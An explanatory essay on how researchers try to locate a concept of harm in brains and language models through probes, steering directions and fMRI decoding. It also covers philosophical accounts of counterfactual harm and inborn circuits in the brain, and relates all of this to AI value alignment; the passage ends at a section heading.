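# Locating Concepts Such as Harm in Brains and Neural Networks, and What It Means for Value Alignment

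## What it means to locate a concept in a network

Harm is an abstract concept. A broken arm and a forged signature look nothing alike, but people recognise that both can harm someone. Large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece, can usually sort such cases too. Something inside the brain or the model must therefore differ between harmful and harmless cases. Neuroscientists look for that difference with scanners and electrodes. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, look for it in the numbers that an artificial network computes. Locating the concept means identifying which cells or numbers carry the difference and showing that the rest of the system responds to them.

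The search for concepts in networks has a practical purpose in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. A designer who wants an AI to avoid harm can write rules, but the rules will miss cases that nobody foresaw. The designer can instead reward whatever a grader approves of, but then the AI learns to get approval, which is only a proxy for harmlessness. An AI trained on human writing has probably already formed some concept of harm, because people often write about harm and the concept helps predict their text. If designers could find that concept, they might use it directly to guide the AI's behaviour.

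In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth reduced the idea to three steps: find the AI's internal concept of what it should aim for, find the internal process that searches for plans, and make that concept the target of the search. The proposal assumes that the AI searches for plans in a way that allows its target to be changed, and that it forms roughly the concepts people use. Wentworth also expected that designers would often have to build the target from the AI's own concepts, and guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express that way than "human values". All of this requires a way to distinguish a concept of harm from something that only resembles one.

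### Neurons, activations and codes

A neuron in the brain is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses to other cells, and its firing rate can rise or fall with what a person sees or thinks about. An artificial neuron is a number. To compute it, the network multiplies incoming numbers by its weights (values set during training), adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. These computations are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layers before it. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

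Such a network could represent harm in a localised code, where a few identifiable units respond to harm and little else, or in a distributed code, where only the pattern across many units represents harm. Neuroscientists call a distributed code in the brain a population code. In a population code, each neuron responds to some degree to a range of inputs, and only the combined response distinguishes the inputs.

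A localised code would be convenient for engineers because they could connect other components to a single neuron that represents harm. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) examined the claim that artificial networks store human concepts in individual units and found the evidence questionable. By its standard, striking pictures of what excites a unit are not enough. The unit should be active when the concept applies and play the same role in the network that the concept plays in human thinking. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers still disagree about how common this is.

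To undo the mixing, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i + b$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in activation space, $f_i(h)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the activation $h$, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one input, which makes each feature more likely to stand for one thing. Researchers then interpret a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and writing a label that seems to fit them. Yu and colleagues had a language model draft the labels and humans check them, but they still treated the effects of intervening on a feature as better evidence of what it means.

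Brain scans give a much blurrier view. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into voxels, millimetre-scale boxes that each hold many thousands of neurons, and tracks blood oxygen in each one. According to *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, the oxygen signal mainly reflects the input to a group of neurons, not the pulses they send on. The signal also lags behind neural activity by a few seconds, and *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* accordingly classes it as an indirect measure.

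For a long time researchers averaged the signal over a whole brain region and asked whether the region was more active in one condition than in another. Multivoxel pattern analysis keeps the differences between voxels that averaging removes. *Canonical template tracking* (Palenciano, Senoussi, et al., 2023) describes each pattern as a point in a space with one axis per voxel, the same geometry as activations in a language model. A classifier learns a boundary between the points from one condition (stories about injury, say) and the points from another, and the analyst tests the boundary on scans not used in training. In a harder test, cross-decoding, the analyst trains the classifier on one task and tests it on a different one. If the boundary still separates the conditions, the pattern is not specific to the first task.

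Analyzing patterns of activity can reveal much more than averaging. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes an early study in which Haxby and colleagues could still use patterns in the visual system to distinguish faces from other objects after excluding the region best known for responding to faces.

### From two piles of text to a direction

The counterpart of that classifier in a language model is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations. A probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026).

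Many probes are linear, which means that they look at an activation along a single line through the space. Behind them stands the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks encode concepts people can understand as straight directions. A concept direction for harm would be a line along which harmfulness grows one way and shrinks the other. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, use harm as their worked case. One collects harmful and harmless prompts, runs the model on each, and records the activation of the last token at a fixed layer. Let $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ be the average of the activations from the harmful prompts and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ the average of the others. The difference-in-means direction is

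$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

The numerator is an arrow from the centre of the harmless cloud to the centre of the harmful one. Dividing the arrow by its length scales it to length one, so only its direction remains.

The same direction $v$ can be used to measure or to intervene. To measure, researchers take the dot product $v \cdot h$, which measures how far an activation $h$ lies along the direction, and treat the result as a harm score. To intervene, they use activation steering, which replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs, and check whether the output changes. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards whatever the direction represents, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away.

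The formula will produce a direction from any two sets of text whose average activations differ, whatever the reason for the difference. The label "harmful" is also much narrower than harm in the dataset that Karlekar and colleagues use, where it means a request that a safety-trained model ought to refuse.

### Decodable, specific, used

Anyone who claims to have found the concept of harm therefore has to show that a simple classifier can decode the concept from the activity, that the signal is specific to harm rather than to something that often occurs with it, and that the system uses the signal, so that changing it changes behaviour.

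Researchers disagree about how many of these a "representation" must pass. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) identified levels of strictness in how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term. At the loosest level, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage requires that the information bear on the system's goals and be in a format that later stages could use. The strictest requires that later stages actually use it. Baker and colleagues don't call any level the correct one, because different research projects need different levels. Value alignment needs the strictest, because adjusting a pattern that carries information about harm doesn't change what the system does if no later stage depends on that pattern. For this purpose, a representation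 is a pattern of activity that carries information about something and that later processing uses.

Decoding is the easiest of the tests to run. The classifier has to be simple, because a sufficiently elaborate one could itself do the processing attributed to the brain or the model. Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object in view, but making the object's identity explicit takes a great deal of further processing. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* likewise argues that how much information a pattern in a scan offers depends on the method available for decoding it.

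How strongly a failure to decode information suggests its absence depends on the recording. With fMRI, the information may be too localised or too fleeting for the scanner to detect, so failure proves little. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that in artificial networks, the failure of every probe anyone tries is strong though defeasible evidence that the information is absent. The difference seems right, since researchers can record every number in a language model but can record brain activity only coarsely.

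Success has its own ambiguity, and Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate it with apples. An experimenter looks for a brain signal of ripeness, using a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green ones are not. Any signal of colour will then pass for a signal of ripeness. The cure is a variety that can be ripe and green. To put the point exactly, write $s$ for the feature of interest (ripeness), $n$ for its companion (colour) and $r$ for the recorded response. Pohl and colleagues define

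$$\text{conditional sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r \mid n)}{H(s \mid n)}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about ripeness that remains once the colour is known. The numerator is the part of that uncertainty which the response removes. A pure colour signal scores 0, and a signal that gives ripeness away completely scores 1. A companion measure, invariance, is $1 - I(n;r \mid s)/H(r \mid s)$, and it drops below 1 when the response still varies with colour among equally ripe apples. A signal specific to harm should do well on both. (Pohl and colleagues keep the word "specificity" for a narrower quantity, the share of the response's variation that the feature explains.)

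Depending on cues doesn't disqualify a signal, though, because all detection of distant or abstract things works through cues. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain processes their output as information about objects. For this reason, *Representation in large language models* warns that not every correlation is spurious. A direction that fails on new material isn't necessarily spurious either. Karlekar and colleagues separate two causes of such failures. The direction may have picked up a feature that merely accompanied the concept in the training texts, or the network may encode the same concept differently in different settings, such as blunt requests and requests framed as role-play. To address these failures, they split the direction into a part that all settings share and a correction for each setting. The drop in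 accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which cause is responsible.

Whether the system uses a signal is a causal question that decoding cannot answer. Ritchie and colleagues argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference from "we can decode it" to "the brain represents it". Their best example is the direction of motion. Most cells in a visual region called MT encode it, while fewer than half of the neurons in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Yet classifiers decode direction more reliably from the primary visual cortex, apparently by exploiting a bias in how the signal spreads across the cortex. Decoding accuracy alone would therefore have led researchers to the wrong region first. Experimenters have also stimulated MT neurons in monkeys and shifted the direction that the animals report seeing, which Pohl and colleagues cite as the kind of evidence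 that establishes use.

Interventions also need controls, because a hard enough push in any direction will change what a language model writes. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) therefore compare directions using pushes that disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They also include random directions as a baseline.

### The weapons museum

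A toy network with two numbers per activation shows how the tests can give different results. Axis 1 records how much harm a text involves, and axis 2 records how much it mentions weapons. Suppose a researcher's harmful texts are mostly threats and attack plans, with an average activation of (2, 3), and the harmless texts are about gardening and bus timetables, with an average of (0, 0). Dividing the difference between the averages, (2, 3), by its length, $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$, gives a direction of about (0.55, 0.83).

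On the researcher's own texts this works well. The harmful average scores 3.6 and the harmless average 0, and if the texts lie close to their averages, a cut-off halfway between, at 1.8, separates them without error. Two new texts then arrive:

| Text | Activation (harm, weapons) | Score | Verdict at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brochure for a weapons museum | (0, 3) | 0.83 × 3 ≈ 2.5 | harmful |
| A letter to trick a widower out of his savings | (2, 0) | 0.55 × 2 ≈ 1.1 | harmless |

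The probe decodes its training set perfectly but ranks these two in the wrong order. Real probes make the museum mistake too. Those that Tsatsos trained flagged 29% to 42% of a set of benign prompts that only sound harmful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probe accuracy fell from over 98% on familiar data to near zero on some unfamiliar sets, and concluded that the probes had learned phrasing and trigger words.

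A network can have a concept of harm despite such failures. In the toy case, axis 1 records harm perfectly, and the failure comes entirely from the researcher's choice of texts. Harm and weapons always occur together in those texts, so knowing whether a text mentions weapons removes all uncertainty about harm. Conditional sensitivity is then undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Even perfect accuracy on such a set can't show whether the signal is specific. The museum brochure and the swindler's letter can help show this because, like the ripe green apples, they separate two properties that otherwise occur together.

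Suppose the researcher now adds many texts of both sorts, balanced so that the two averages, and therefore the plain difference in means, stay the same. Within each group, mention of weapons now has a variance of 9 and harm a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. A probe can account for this spread by using the Fisher discriminant, which Sadeghi and Becker place at one end of the range of directions they compare. It is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-group covariance. Here that means dividing each component of the mean difference by its variance, which gives (2/1, 3/9), or about (0.99, 0.16) after scaling. The museum brochure now scores 0.5 and the letter 2.0, which is the right order.

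In real models, the direction that best detects a concept is usually not the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the mean difference as those that probed best. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. Assume that later layers read the concept through a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, and that all we know about $w$ is that it gives harmful texts a higher average than harmless ones. A push along a direction $u$ changes that sum in proportion to $w \cdot u$. The mean difference is the only direction that increases the sum for every such $w$. A push along any other direction could leave the sum unchanged or reduce it, depending on $w$.

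This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the readings it permits in the toy network include $w = (0, 1)$, a system that responds to weapons and ignores harm. The mean difference is a safe direction to intervene along because it combines the concept with the features that occur with it.

So a direction can pass the test of use but fail the test of specificity. Subtracting 3.6 units of the original arrow, (0.55, 0.83), from an average harmful text moves the activation from (2, 3) to (0, 0), which removes two units of harm and three units of talk about weapons. If later layers depend only on axis 1, the behaviour still changes as the experimenter hoped, and the experimenter may well mistake this arrow for the model's concept of harm. An AI trained to keep its score on this arrow low would have a stronger incentive to avoid the museum brochure, which scores 2.5, than the swindler's letter,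 which scores 1.1.

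## What a detector of harm would have to compute

In the toy network, axis 1 recorded harm by stipulation. A real network has to compute it from text or images, and how difficult that is depends on what harm is. The swindler's letter harms the widower because he ends up poorer than if it had never reached him. Most philosophical work on harm starts from this kind of comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise.

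Under the counterfactual comparative account, an act or event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, makes "otherwise" precise by comparing the person's situation with the closest possible world in which the event doesn't occur, roughly the one that differs least from ours in other respects. According to *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), an LSE notice of new work, such accounts are still dominant. A detector built on one has to estimate how well off the person would have been without the event, which no input contains because that alternative never happened.

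### Two treatments with eighty survivors

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula and illustrated it with a medical example. Suppose 100 patients have a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment A saves 30 of the 50 who would have died and kills nobody. Treatment B saves 40 of those 50 but causes a fatal allergic reaction in 20 patients, 10 of whom would have lived without treatment.

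| Treatment | Would have died, lives | Would have died, dies | Would have lived, lives | Would have lived, dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

A hospital that counts survivors finds 80 under each treatment. Only B has victims, though, and they are the 10 people in the last column. To measure the harm, write $a$ for the act, $y$ for its outcome and $U(y)$ for how good that outcome is for the person affected. Let $\bar a$ be a default act, here giving no treatment, and $Y_{\bar a}$ the outcome that the default would have produced. If we leave out the patient's background, the harm of an act that has already had its outcome is

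$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(y^*)-U(y)\}$$

The sum runs over everything that could have happened under the default. The maximum discards the cases in which the person would have been no better off. Before anyone acts, the expected harm averages this over the possible outcomes:

$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid a]=\sum_y P(y\mid a)\,h(a,y)$$

Survival counts as 1 and death as 0. Survivors contribute no harm. None of the 20 patients who die under A would have lived without it, so their deaths contribute no harm either, and A's expected harm is 0. Half of the 20 who die under B would have lived without it, so each of the 20 deaths scores 0.5, even though the outcome is the same as for those who die under A. B's expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

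Richens and colleagues define benefit as the mirror image of harm and prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. That gain is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for B, so an agent that maximises survival is indifferent between the treatments. To make it prefer A, designers can subtract $\lambda h$ from its utility, where $\lambda$ sets the extra weight given to harm. In a model of dosing for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

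A detector given only outcomes cannot tell A from B. One that is also given each patient's treatment could learn to score deaths after B as worse, and this would work as long as the treatments stayed the same. If the manufacturers then changed both drugs so that A caused the allergy and B no longer did, an agent following the old scores would choose A, and retraining it on those scores wouldn't help. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the act and the outcome, some change in how acts lead to outcomes would make the objective favour needlessly harmful acts, provided outcomes matter enough to the person affected.

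A clinical trial would not necessarily reveal the harm either. A randomised trial of B would find 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it. Given those figures, B could have harmed nobody, if all 20 deaths per 100 treated patients were among people the disease would have killed anyway, or it could have harmed 20 in every 100. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Path-specific harm decomposition* that even randomised experiments only bound the fraction of people harmed, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the treatment. The figure of 10 in the example comes from knowing that the allergy strikes regardless of whether a patient could have fought off the disease. A network with the full concept of harm would need this kind of causal knowledge.

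### Preemption, omission and the baseline

The counterfactual account has odd implications in some cases, the best known of which involve Batman. In the preemption case, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack hadn't, so the simple account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends a version of the account against such cases but reports that they have led some philosophers to consider giving up the notion of harm altogether, including Ben Bradley, who called it "a Frankensteinian jumble".

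Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, answered Bradley with a definition that borrows a more refined notion of cause. Their model assigns the actual outcome $o$ a utility $u(o)$ and adds a default utility $d$, the level against which we judge how the person has fared. An act $x$ harms the person if both of these hold:

- $u(o)<d$, so the person ends up below the default.
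- For some alternative act $x'$ and some better outcome $o'$, doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

The refinement is in the meaning of "caused". To test whether an act caused an outcome, we may change the act while holding some other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

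Richens and colleagues deal with preemption by counting only effects along chosen causal paths. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, they ignore the path from Alice's act through Eve's. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets an analyst choose paths to get a desired verdict. In reply, Richens and colleagues offer a case in which holding facts fixed gives the wrong answer. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have fired if the officer had tried. The soldier dies either way, but if we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired, the rescue succeeds, and the officer counts as having harmed him. Most people would say the officer did not harm him. So neither repair gets every case right, although both handle the cannonball.

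With omissions, the simple account has the opposite problem and counts too much as harm. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but Batman has only failed to benefit him. Beckers and colleagues get this right by setting the default as Robin having no clubs. They then change the story to a waiter whom Batman doesn't tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, they set the default as receiving one, so Batman harms the waiter. In much of Europe, he doesn't. The two stories have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities, so the difference comes entirely from what people expect, and a detector would need information about local customs.

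The choice of baseline also affects the treatment example. Richens and colleagues measured A and B against no treatment, which is how people usually discuss the harms of a medicine. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern compared each treatment with every available option and took being cured as the default. The amount of harm is then

$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,u(o'))-u(o)\}$$

for whichever alternative makes it largest. Of the 20 patients who die under A, B would have cured 16, if reactions to the two drugs are independent. A therefore harms 16 patients in 100. B harms all 20 who die of the allergy, including the 10 whom the disease would have killed, because the drug got there first, like Batman's heart attack. A still comes out less harmful, but "only B harms" holds only with no treatment as the baseline. Beckers and colleagues think that baseline is a bad one because a hospital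 that treated nobody would then harm nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the baseline is part of the question. A doctor who neglects a patient does harm by comparison with what doctors are supposed to do, and a passer-by with no duty of care does not.

Some statisticians would drop the counterfactual comparison. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that it can produce a circular ranking of three options. In their invented example, one-sixth of untreated tuberculosis patients die and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with an infection that resists even strong drugs. Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave the rest with an infection that resists weak drugs. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics make at least as many patients better off as worse off, as do weak antibiotics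 compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would have. Sawant and Stensrud prefer a measure called interventionist harm, which exists when a treatment's average utility is lower than that of the standard care. This measure can't produce a circular ranking because it compares averages.

By that definition, neither A nor B harms anyone, since both raise average survival from 50% to 80%, and a detector could rely on outcomes alone. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that people who use either definition will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. This may well be enough for choosing a policy, but it doesn't tell us whether B harmed the particular patient who has just died of it, and people often ask that sort of question about harm.

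### One template or several categories

Richens and colleagues also describe two cases that no purely causal definition can distinguish. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops a better thief, Eve, from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies quickly. The two causal models are identical, but intuitively Alice harms Bob only in the first case. Richens and colleagues get both verdicts by counting only Alice's direct effect in the theft and her total effect in the shooting. They treat the shooting differently because Alice fired to spare Bob the torture, so how they apply the formula depends on her motive, which is not part of the formula.

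In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, the psychologists Schein and Gray define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient, where "patient" means whoever suffers the damage. In their theory, people perceive harm intuitively and by degrees, so what they perceive need not match what a careful calculation would find. According to *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an article on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people judge an act that breaks a norm by comparing it with this template, and the closer the match, the more robustly they condemn it.

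Dyadic morality applies this one template to all of morality. Dyadic theorists argue in The Psychologist, a British magazine, that people fill in a victim when an offence has no obvious one. In a 2025 book, *Outraged*, Gray repeated that perceived harm is at the core of every moral judgment, according to Deseret News (2025).

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, treats care/harm as one moral concern alongside fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. Someone who condemns the burning of a flag may be responding to disloyalty without thinking of a victim. If they then argue that the burning hurts veterans, they may be justifying their reaction after the fact. According to a critique published by SPSP, dyadic morality's reduction of everything to harm is parsimonious but may be too good to be true.

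If dyadic morality is right, one pattern of activity should appear whenever people judge an act wrong, whether it is a beating, a betrayal or a desecration, and it should get stronger as the perceived harm increases. A classifier trained to tell beatings from neutral acts should then recognise betrayals too. If moral foundations theory is right, each category should have its own pattern, and the classifier should do much worse on betrayals. Researchers have since looked for both results in brains and in language models.

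Neither result would settle the matter alone. A classifier that recognises betrayals may have learned a signal for wrongness in general, or for unpleasantness. Schein and Gray themselves say that norm violation and negative feeling drive condemnation alongside perceived harm, and in a typical set of stories all of these rise and fall together. Adding offences that harm nobody may not separate them, because dyadic theorists expect people to see harm in those as well. An experimenter would have to ask each participant how much harm they perceived and check whether the pattern follows the answers. Finding separate patterns would not rule out a shared template either, because people can tell a betrayal from a beating, so the two must differ somewhere in the brain. An experiment would therefore need to test whether the patterns share a component, and whether that component follows perceived harm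 when wrongness and unpleasantness stay constant.

Dyadic morality and moral foundations theory both tie harm to other minds. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that moral judgment rests on perceiving two minds, one that intends and one that suffers. Moral foundations theory does not use this two-mind template, but its care/harm category concerns suffering, which is a mental state. A person who objects to kicking a dog but not a football must somehow represent that the dog can suffer. This requires less than dyadic morality does, since it leaves out the kicker's intentions.

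Applying the formal definitions also requires understanding another mind, because $U$ is usually the utility of the person affected. To know that Robin would have been better off with the golf clubs, a detector has to know that he would have liked them. Beckers and colleagues allow exceptions, such as using a parent's view of what is good for a child who wants ice cream. A detector would then have to represent the child's wish and also recognise that the wish doesn't determine what is good for the child.

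### A cry of pain

Some signs of harm can be detected without representing an alternative course of events or anyone's intentions. A cry of pain is loud and has a characteristic sound, so a fairly simple circuit could pick it out. In text, words such as "screamed" and "blood" can play the same role. Cues like these often accompany harm and take little computation to detect.

A detector that adds up such cues would roughly implement the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's definition, on which one harms people by causing them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings has harmed them, although having half a jackpot is not a bad state to be in. The victim may not notice the theft, and then the detector would have no cue.

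Cues of harm also appear when there is no harm. Beckers and colleagues discuss a rescue in which Veronica grabs the arm of Betty, who is drowning, and breaks it while pulling her out. If the only alternative was to let Betty drown, the rescue didn't harm her, even if she screamed. If Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking the arm, whether the rescue harmed Betty depends on the default, although she would sound the same as in the first case.

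The observer's own reaction is also a cue to harm. In *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022) distinguish the perception of harm from visceral arousal, the gut feeling that may come with it. A recording that tracks heart rate does not necessarily track harm, because riding a roller coaster can also make the heart race.

Cases in which the cue, the counterfactual comparison and the intention come apart would show which of them a detector follows:

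| Case | Sign of distress | Worse off than otherwise | Someone intends damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beating | yes | yes | yes |
| A rescue that breaks an arm, with drowning as the only alternative | yes | no | no |
| A theft that the victim never notices | no | yes | yes |
| A fatal heart attack during sleep | no | yes | no |
| A poisoning that fails because the poison is stale | no | no | yes |

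A probe trained only on beatings and bus timetables could be detecting the property in any of the three columns. On the other rows, a detector of distress would flag the broken arm and miss the theft. A detector that compares outcomes with their alternatives would flag the theft and the heart attack. One that mainly detects bad intentions would miss the heart attack and, although the stale poison hurt nobody, flag that case.

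## How inborn brain circuits could respond to learned concepts

Maya sees her friend Tom shut his fingers in a car door. He yells, and she winces. A simple distress detector could explain the wince. But Maya would also wince if she only read about the accident in a text from Tom. To react to the text, her brain has to use concepts she has learned, such as Tom, fingers, car doors and pain.

Nearly everyone minds when a friend gets hurt, which suggests that genes play a part. But Maya inherited her genes before she met Tom or learned to read. The cells that now carry her concept of Tom didn't carry it when she was born, and different cells would carry it in someone else's brain. It is therefore hard to see how an inborn circuit could attach a feeling to the concept.

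Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, calls this the symbol grounding problem, a term the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had used for the broader question of how symbols in a thinking system connect to things in the world. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes compares what a person knows to a vast table of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Knowing roughly which part of the brain holds a type of information wouldn't help much, because news that one acquaintance finds you attractive and news that another does contain the same types of information, yet can provoke very different feelings.

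### Turner's tree

In a 2022 essay, *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that the genome cannot specify a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death, family or being cheated. He compares the problem to designing an AI that values trees. The AI will probably form some concept of a tree, but before training nobody can write a program that will find it in the finished network, because nobody knows which circuits will encode it or how. The genome faces the same obstacle in the brain. It can still specify circuits attached to the senses, such as a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive along predictable nerves.

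Turner doubts that an inborn circuit could find the concept of a person by checking the same place in every brain, even though human brains share a layout. People born blind develop quite different functional areas, so the circuit would miss the concept in their brains, yet they care about others. Turner's last published estimate of the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events was 3%.

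One commenter replied that the genome could encode predictions of where concepts will form. If the distances between concepts are similar in everyone, and the simplest sensory concepts (something hot touching an elbow, for example) have known positions, then those positions would determine the rest. Turner thought the example of blindness refuted this too. The commenter answered that the physical differences in blind people's brains might not affect the concept of a person or the process that checks for it. Someone else suggested that inborn circuits could search for structures that tend to form around certain ideas, instead of checking a fixed location in the brain, but knew of no good way to do this.

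Another commenter proposed that the genome could point to a concept with examples. It might store the equivalent of ten compressed pictures of trees, and the grown brain could search for the neuron that responds to them most strongly. It might also identify death as the thing that follows serious illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Turner compared this to alignment proposals that nobody can immediately refute but that fail when tried. People may fear death without such a pointer, since death would prevent them from getting almost everything else they want. One participant noted that people would hate to have an arm turned into a balloon animal, even though evolution did not prepare them for that.

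A more promising reply starts from imprinting. During a critical period 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees, which in nature is nearly always its mother. In her absence, goslings have followed boots and boxes. In *Symbol grounding and human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that a crude inborn detector could respond to anything roughly mother-like, and that its signal could train a second circuit to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The training would stop permanently when the critical period ends, leaving the gosling attached to one particular goose even though its genome contains no information about her. Turner objected that imprinting depends on things the animal can see directly, so the genome never needed access to a concept. That is true of geese, but it leaves open whether a crude detector could also train a circuit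 to respond to something more abstract.

Another commenter suggested that inborn circuits could respond to learned concepts. They argued that evolution produced circuits for hunger, mating and fleeing long before the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting those circuits' signals. The thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can then set off the old fear response, although no gene specifies what a weapon is. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this mechanism but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts.

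Turner and Quintin Pope, who developed a wider theory of learned values together, agree that genes influence values indirectly. They reject only the claim that a circuit can recognize an abstract concept without learning to. Byrnes's account does not rely on such a circuit, so it is compatible with Turner's argument.

### Two subsystems

In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of an online series on brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The cortex builds a model of the world by learning to predict sensory input.

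The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows inborn rules. Some rules produce behaviour directly, such as getting goosebumps in the cold. Others determine the rewards and training signals it sends to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes uses these signals to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to seek status, although their cortices learn in broadly similar ways.

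Each subsystem needs its own processing of sights and sounds. Mice run from an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a bird of prey. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn to represent such blobs, but the genome cannot connect the relevant cells to an escape circuit, because it does not determine which cells they will be. The superior colliculus, a separate and mostly inborn visual area, has predictable wiring, so it can trigger the escape. Similarly, when Tom shuts his fingers in the door, Maya's brain processes the event twice. Her cortex works out that Tom has hurt his hand, while her brainstem registers only a face, a human voice and something that sounds like a scream.

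Reasonable evidence supports inborn detectors of this kind. Newborns attend to faces and speech sounds, and Byrnes attributes this to the brainstem. The inborn part may be quite small, however. One of Turner's commenters says psychologists have moved away from the idea of an inborn fear of spiders and now favour an inborn tendency to look at spider-like shapes, which makes the fear easier to learn.

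Researchers have traced some social drives in rodents to particular cells. Adam Marblestone, a scientist who has worked on both AI and neuroscience, describes two examples in an essay for Asterisk. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when company returns. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a hypothalamic circuit that combines an animal's internal drive with social contact to control mating. These findings make an inborn circuit that reacts to another animal's pain more plausible, although they don't show that either of these circuits does so.

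Marblestone also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types. A system with many specialised rules would need such variety, whereas a learning system can repeat a generic design. The finding is weaker evidence for social instincts in particular, because these regions also regulate body temperature, hormones and breathing.

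### From a scream to a text message

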